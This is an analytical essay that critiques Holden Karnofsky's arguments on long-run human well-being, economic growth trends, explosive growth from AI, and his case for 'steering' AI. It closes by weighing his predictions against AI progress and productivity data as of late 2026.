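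Nobody has a homicide rate for the whole world, so Karnofsky estimated one to combine these deaths with homicides. He assumed 100 homicides per 100,000 people a year everywhere before the 13th century. After that, he lowered the rate for Europe, which he assumed had a fifth of the world's population, and kept it at 100 elsewhere until the early 19th century. On these assumptions, total violent deaths come to about 111 per 100,000 in the 12th century and 114 in the 18th, when the European homicide rate was 3.2.

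Karnofsky also tried assuming that homicide fell everywhere as it did in Europe. Under that assumption, the 18th-century total is only about 37, a third of the 12th-century figure. Whether violence fell before the Industrial Revolution therefore depends mostly on what happened outside Europe, where he had no data. In 2015 he thought violence had probably declined overall, but by 2021 he considered the trend unclear. Rates have been low since the mid-20th century, though he warns that huge wars sometimes follow long periods of relative peace.

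### Since 1800

Karnofsky's claims about the period after 1800 are much better supported than those about earlier periods. He finds "impressive, consistent improvement" in poverty, hunger, health and education. Extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820. Since 1800, child mortality has fallen and literacy has risen. Working hours have fallen in rich countries since 1870. But obesity has increased since 1975 and deaths from drug use have increased since 1990, while suicide rates have changed little.

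Many of these data series cover much less than two centuries. The data on depression and anxiety begin in 1990, and those on European life satisfaction in 1973. Karnofsky found no good data on job satisfaction or meaning, but guesses that both have improved because people have more choice.

One reader objected to the ratings for poverty and conflict. About 85 percent of people still live on less than $30 a day, and that share has barely changed in most countries since 1981. The evidence on violence came largely from Europe, while conflicts between non-government armed groups have increased sharply since 2010, many of them in Africa and the Middle East. The poverty figures don't contradict Karnofsky, who was tracking much deeper poverty, but "consistent" is too strong a word for progress that many people haven't shared in.

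Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, had already reached a similar conclusion using a different method. His *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses six measures of well-being that go back to 1000 BCE: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, military power (a proxy for technology) and the share of people living in democracies. All six changed little until about 1800 and then improved enormously. Global life expectancy varied by perhaps five years before industrialization, then rose by about 36 years by 2000.

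Some of the flatness comes from how Muehlhauser drew the lines. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew gently sloping lines based on what historians generally believe. His democracy data start in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. The scale also hides early changes. Estimates by the economist Brad DeLong put world income per person between $90 and $200 a year until 1800 and at $6,539 in 2000. A doubling from $90 to $180 is barely visible on a chart that tall, though people at the time would surely have noticed it. Still, the rise after 1800 is far too large for these choices to explain. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness, and he left out the start of agriculture because the evidence was so limited.

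Both men ask only about humans. Karnofsky calls the rise of factory farming "a massive negative development" and thinks a chart for animals would look very different. He leaves animals out of his main chart because including them would make the overall picture too hard to judge. This is a very large omission, since people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive, most of them chickens. Karnofsky's conclusion that life is better than ever applies only to humans, and he does not claim that the world as a whole has improved.

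### How he drew the single curve

Karnofsky first charted quality of life against years, and the time before agriculture took up nearly all of the chart. He then replaced the years with the number of people born so far, so each person takes up the same width and the crowded recent centuries become visible.

Karnofsky explains in a footnote that the height of the curve is mostly the logarithm of world income per person, so every doubling of income raises the curve by the same amount. The height does not come from the 16 properties. He chose income because it fitted his impression, from making the table, that most things in the world change together.

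Income alone would produce no dip at the start of agriculture. Karnofsky creates one by giving the earlier period a bonus. He assumes that 75 percent of people were then nomadic and egalitarian, the midpoint of a guessed range of 50 to 100 percent, and counts this as "an effective 4x multiple on per-capita income". His wording leaves unclear how the two numbers combine:

- If everyone before agriculture gets the full bonus, income is multiplied by 4.
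- If only the nomadic 75 percent get it, average income is multiplied by 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.
- If only the nomadic 75 percent get it and he averages the logarithms, the multiple is 4 to the power of 0.75, or about 2.8.

However it is interpreted, the bonus is much larger than the growth in income over the next 11,000 years. By Karnofsky's figures, income grew by less than 15 percent before 500 BCE, not at all from then until 1000 CE, by about 20 percent from 1000 to 1300, and by another 20 percent from 1300 to 1700. Income in 1700 was therefore at most about 1.7 times its starting level (1.15 × 1.2 × 1.2). The curve must remain below its pre-agricultural height until after 1700, whatever happened to people's health or freedom in between.

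The drop is steep partly because Karnofsky also assumes that farming societies accounted for all population growth after 10,000 BCE. World population rose from about 4 million to 10 million by 7000 BCE, so a constant 3 million nomads fell from 75 percent of humanity to 30 percent.

The dip thus appears only because of the bonus Karnofsky added, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". His reasons for it, chiefly slavery, hierarchy and violence, don't imply a multiple of 4 rather than 2 or 10. He picked a number that would keep early life solidly below life today. On DeLong's income estimates, only a multiple of more than 30 would put foragers above people today.

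## How his reading of history enters the argument about AI

Karnofsky's argument about AI depends more on how much has changed since 1800 than on how well foragers lived. He reasons that if the last two centuries are so unlike everything before them, nobody should assume that the next one will resemble the last few decades. The evidence on quality of life matters later, when he asks whether even faster change would be good for people.

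### The crowded end of the table

Karnofsky divided the twelve columns of his table very unevenly:

| Period | Columns | Columns per century |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistory (hundreds of thousands of years) | 1 | under 0.001 |
| First 6,000 or so years of civilization | 3 | 0.05 |
| Next 300 years | 2 | 0.67 |
| Last 200 or so years | 6 | 3 |

Karnofsky's summary gives a recent century 60 times as much space as a century of early civilization. He infers that more has happened in the last 200 years than in the million or more before them. He denies that this is recency bias, because he found it very hard to summarize the history of empowerment and well-being without giving recent times far more space.

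The column count is weak evidence on its own, since Karnofsky decided where each column starts and ends. Taken literally, six of twelve columns would mean that as much has happened since about 1800 as in all earlier time, not more. His trouble fitting recent events into fewer columns is better evidence, but that may be because his sources cover the recent past more fully.

*This Can't Go On*, an essay in Karnofsky's AI series, offers a check that doesn't depend on his own columns. *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky also cites a dataset that ranks historical figures by their coverage in reference works. It begins in 800 BC and has more than ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before. In a footnote, he concedes that works like Asimov's may favor the recent past, though he thinks the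 broad impression is accurate.

Both checks cover science and invention, which are only part of his lens. They also divide history at 1500, so they can't show that the years since 1800 stand out. Karnofsky is right about the last two centuries, but measurements such as child mortality and income are better evidence for his view than the table. They don't depend on how much space an editor gives them, and they changed far more after 1800 than before.

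Karnofsky says that making the table is what first gave him the feeling of "Sitting in a rocket ship that just took off", rather than of playing a small part in a long chain of generations. He had used the same image in an interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published on 19 August 2021, almost six weeks before the post. He said then that, seen against the whole of history, we "just live on this rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

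In the interview, Karnofsky uses the image to answer an objection he once made. For years, people had told him to work on AI instead of helping the poor. He replied that randomized trials supported bed nets, while a claim about the most important event in history needed a great deal of evidence, which nobody had given him. He thought that because the economy had grown by a few percent a year for generations, anyone who predicted explosive growth had to explain why that would change. When he looked at thousands of years of history, he saw that steady growth of a few percent was itself new.

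Karnofsky gives other reasons for changing his mind. He came to think that AI experts were silent about very advanced AI because they hadn't thought about when it would arrive, not because they had a detailed objection. He also found estimates that it could well arrive this century more persuasive than arguments about how much it would matter. He first met people who worried about AI in 2007, but he didn't want to spend all his working time on the subject until about 2020 or 2021. His view of history removed a reason to doubt the AI forecasts, but the forecasts themselves rest on other evidence.

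### Why growth can't continue at today's rate

The main calculation in *This Can't Go On*, which Karnofsky adapted from the blog Overcoming Bias, has five steps:

1. Suppose the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. It then doubles about every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years it has doubled about 234 times. It is now 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size.
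3. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky gets this number by dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind.
4. People could not get beyond the galaxy in that time without traveling far faster than light.
5. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's.

Some readers replied that an economy can grow without using more material, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky tests this idea in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10⁷ times the world's annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's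 output, and 2 percent growth would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this adds only about 116 years to his answer.) Another 1,200 years later, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky says this makes thousands of years of steady growth very hard to believe in, though it is not a proof.

The calculation doesn't show when growth will slow, and growth could decline gently for many centuries without reaching any physical limit. Since 8,200 years is 82 centuries, Karnofsky concludes only that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. That is remarkable, but it is a much weaker claim than that this is the most important century.

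Karnofsky describes three ways today's growth could end. It could fade away (stagnation), a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic could ruin civilization or kill everyone (collapse), or growth could speed up until it reaches the limits of what is possible (explosion). An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years.

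AI could cause explosive economic growth by adding minds. For most of history, a larger economy fed more people, and more people produced more ideas for enlarging it. This loop has weakened because people in richer countries now have fewer children. Cold Takes' guide to the series explains that an ability to copy human minds could restart it. AI systems that do research would have the same effect, because output would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again.

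Karnofsky prompted his colleague Tom Davidson to investigate this possibility. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson judged both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. The number of researchers had grown exponentially for 80 years, while income per person had grown only at a constant rate, apparently because new ideas were getting harder to find. If population growth slows and AI doesn't make up for the resulting shortfall in researchers, economic growth will probably slow too.

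### Whether growth was already accelerating

Karnofsky writes that an explosion "would arguably be right on trend". Economists and forecasters disagree about what the trend has been.

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy studied the long-run growth of the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world output that begin in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people producing $400 each. Under exponential growth, an economy takes the same time to double each time, but Roodman found that the world economy tended to double faster as it grew. A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings that take 1,000 years, 500 years, 250 years and so on never add up to more than 2,000 years.

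Roodman added random shocks to the curve, fitted it to the data and ran thousands of simulations from 2019 onward. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman calls this an impossible future, and Karnofsky takes it to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it reached its limits.

Roodman's model fits the most important years poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model implies. As a warning about such curves, Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended one for world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time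 Roodman wrote.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts the data. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer made the classic case that growth has accelerated over the long run. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also found almost nothing to suggest that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

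A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the early figures are poor, but argues that they therefore can't count against steady acceleration either. He also thinks that one accelerating curve is simpler than a series of separate stages, and fits the better data from after 1500 much more closely. Karnofsky's columns were already getting denser before 1800, but this adds little support for steady acceleration because he chose their boundaries. The evidence is too weak to call an explosion "on trend" with any confidence.

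In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" and asks what would follow if it failed. If growth instead came in stages, with one before farming, one after it and one since the Industrial Revolution, a faster stage could follow. He cites a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson extended the pattern of past stages and got an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Even if the economy took two years to double in the next stage, and the stage lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in 40 years. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to think that stages follow a pattern, and two past transitions are very few to extrapolate from.

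Karnofsky concludes that without the accelerating curve his argument would be somewhat weaker, but its conclusions would still be about right. This is reasonable, because with or without the curve, history includes at least one enormous change in the growth rate, which is enough to show that another is possible. He has to rely on what AI can do to show that another is likely.

### Whether faster change would be better

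Karnofsky turns to the value of progress in Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, which interrupts "Has Life Gotten Better?" to explain why long-run trends matter. He compares the world to a ship and describes five ways of trying to help the people on it:

- **Rowing** means speeding up science, technology and growth, so that people can do more of whatever they want.
- **Steering** means anticipating particular developments, such as climate change or advanced AI, and acting in advance.
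- **Anchoring** means preventing change, or going back to how things were a generation or two ago.
- **Equity** means making the world fairer, for example by giving poor people more money or marginalized groups more say.
- **Mutiny** means challenging the whole system, for example capitalism.

Karnofsky supports rowing mostly because it has worked. He thinks someone in the year 0 could not have told whether more wealth and technology would make life better. They reduce disease and hunger, but they also damage the environment and make worse disasters possible, and people may spend the time they save competing for status. The last two centuries went well for most people, but the earlier record is unclear. He therefore expects rowing to keep helping for at least the next few decades, but he would approach a dramatic acceleration "with caution rather than excitement".

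Rowing was only part of the reason for the gains of those two centuries. Karnofsky also calls the record of equity very good, and says civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid played a large part. These took decades of campaigning and lawmaking. If AI made the economy double every year, people might not have time for the kind of efforts that spread earlier gains. This is another reason for the caution he recommends.

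Karnofsky acknowledges that steering has a poor record. Communists aimed at a particular long-term future, with terrible results. He knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a development more than 10 to 20 years away and successfully did something about it. Others have suggested the protection of the ozone layer and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as examples.

Karnofsky supports steering anyway, because he thinks the most important coming events are easier to foresee than they used to be. He thinks AI and climate change are both highly likely to have massive effects this century, and he considers today's long-range forecasters more rigorous than their predecessors. But many people who failed at steering were also sure they could see what was coming, so his case depends on whether the new forecasts turn out to be better.

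People may also see an obstacle clearly and still be unable to avoid it. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. He would let people develop most technologies quickly and fix problems as they arise, but he makes an exception for AI because it could be the second "advanced species", after humans, able to invent technology and transform the world. He would like AI progress to be slower, but thinks it would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, since many of the remaining developers want to race. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in the safety policy whose development he led. As GovAI explains, the company argues that it would fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in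 Anthropic through his wife, so this conclusion also suits his financial interests.

Karnofsky relies on thousands of years of history to show that the present is unstable, but he also writes in the post that, because the present is so unusual, there are "pretty serious limits to how much we can learn from history". These claims are compatible if he uses history only to show that steady growth is not the normal state of the world. They conflict when he says that an explosion in growth would continue the trend, or when he expects a few more good decades because the last two centuries were good. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within those decades. If it does, the past benefits of "rowing", his term for speeding up technological and economic progress, will be a poor guide to what follows.

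### The predictions in late 2026

AI has advanced quickly since Karnofsky wrote the series. In the 2021 interview, he guessed that no AI could yet do whatever a person can do in one second. He expected systems to get closer to that, and then perhaps to what people can do in 10 or 100 seconds. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also prove major theorems and do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Karnofsky's statement that "a few decades could be plenty" for AI to transform the world now looks cautious.

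The economic effects are much smaller so far. In *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, Bove (2026) recalls the economist Robert Solow's joke from the 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with a rise of only 0.07 percent in how efficiently the economy uses labor and equipment, adjusted for how hard companies work them.

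The economist Chad Syverson gave a somewhat more hopeful account for EIG, a think tank, in August 2026. Annual productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, and AI may already be contributing. If the higher rate lasted ten years, income per person would end up 7 percent higher than it otherwise would. He calls this substantial but hardly unprecedented, since the United States had a similar boom from 1995 to 2004. Spending on AI infrastructure is easier to detect than any gain in productivity, and Syverson writes that by 2025 it was unmistakable even in national investment statistics.

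These figures don't refute Karnofsky's argument, because he expects explosive growth only once AI can do essentially all the work of research. This also makes his argument harder to test, since ordinary growth is compatible with it until then. Progress within AI research should be an earlier sign of whether he is right.

In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky gives even odds that once a single AI system is about as good at AI research as a person, the next six to twelve months will bring as much progress as several earlier years. He imagines an AI company that suddenly hires a million copies of its few dozen best researchers. Skeptics point out that the company would have no more computer chips for experiments than before. Karnofsky replies that companies already make enormous offers to individual researchers, which would be strange if only chips mattered. A company with so many researchers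 would also look for improvements that need fewer chips.

Karnofsky accepts that discoveries get harder as they accumulate. He says that over the last 50 years the number of researchers has grown while their total output has stayed level or fallen slightly. He expects AI to add enough researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty. There is good historical evidence that discoveries get harder, but none for how much a million extra researchers would achieve, because no field has ever gained so many at once.
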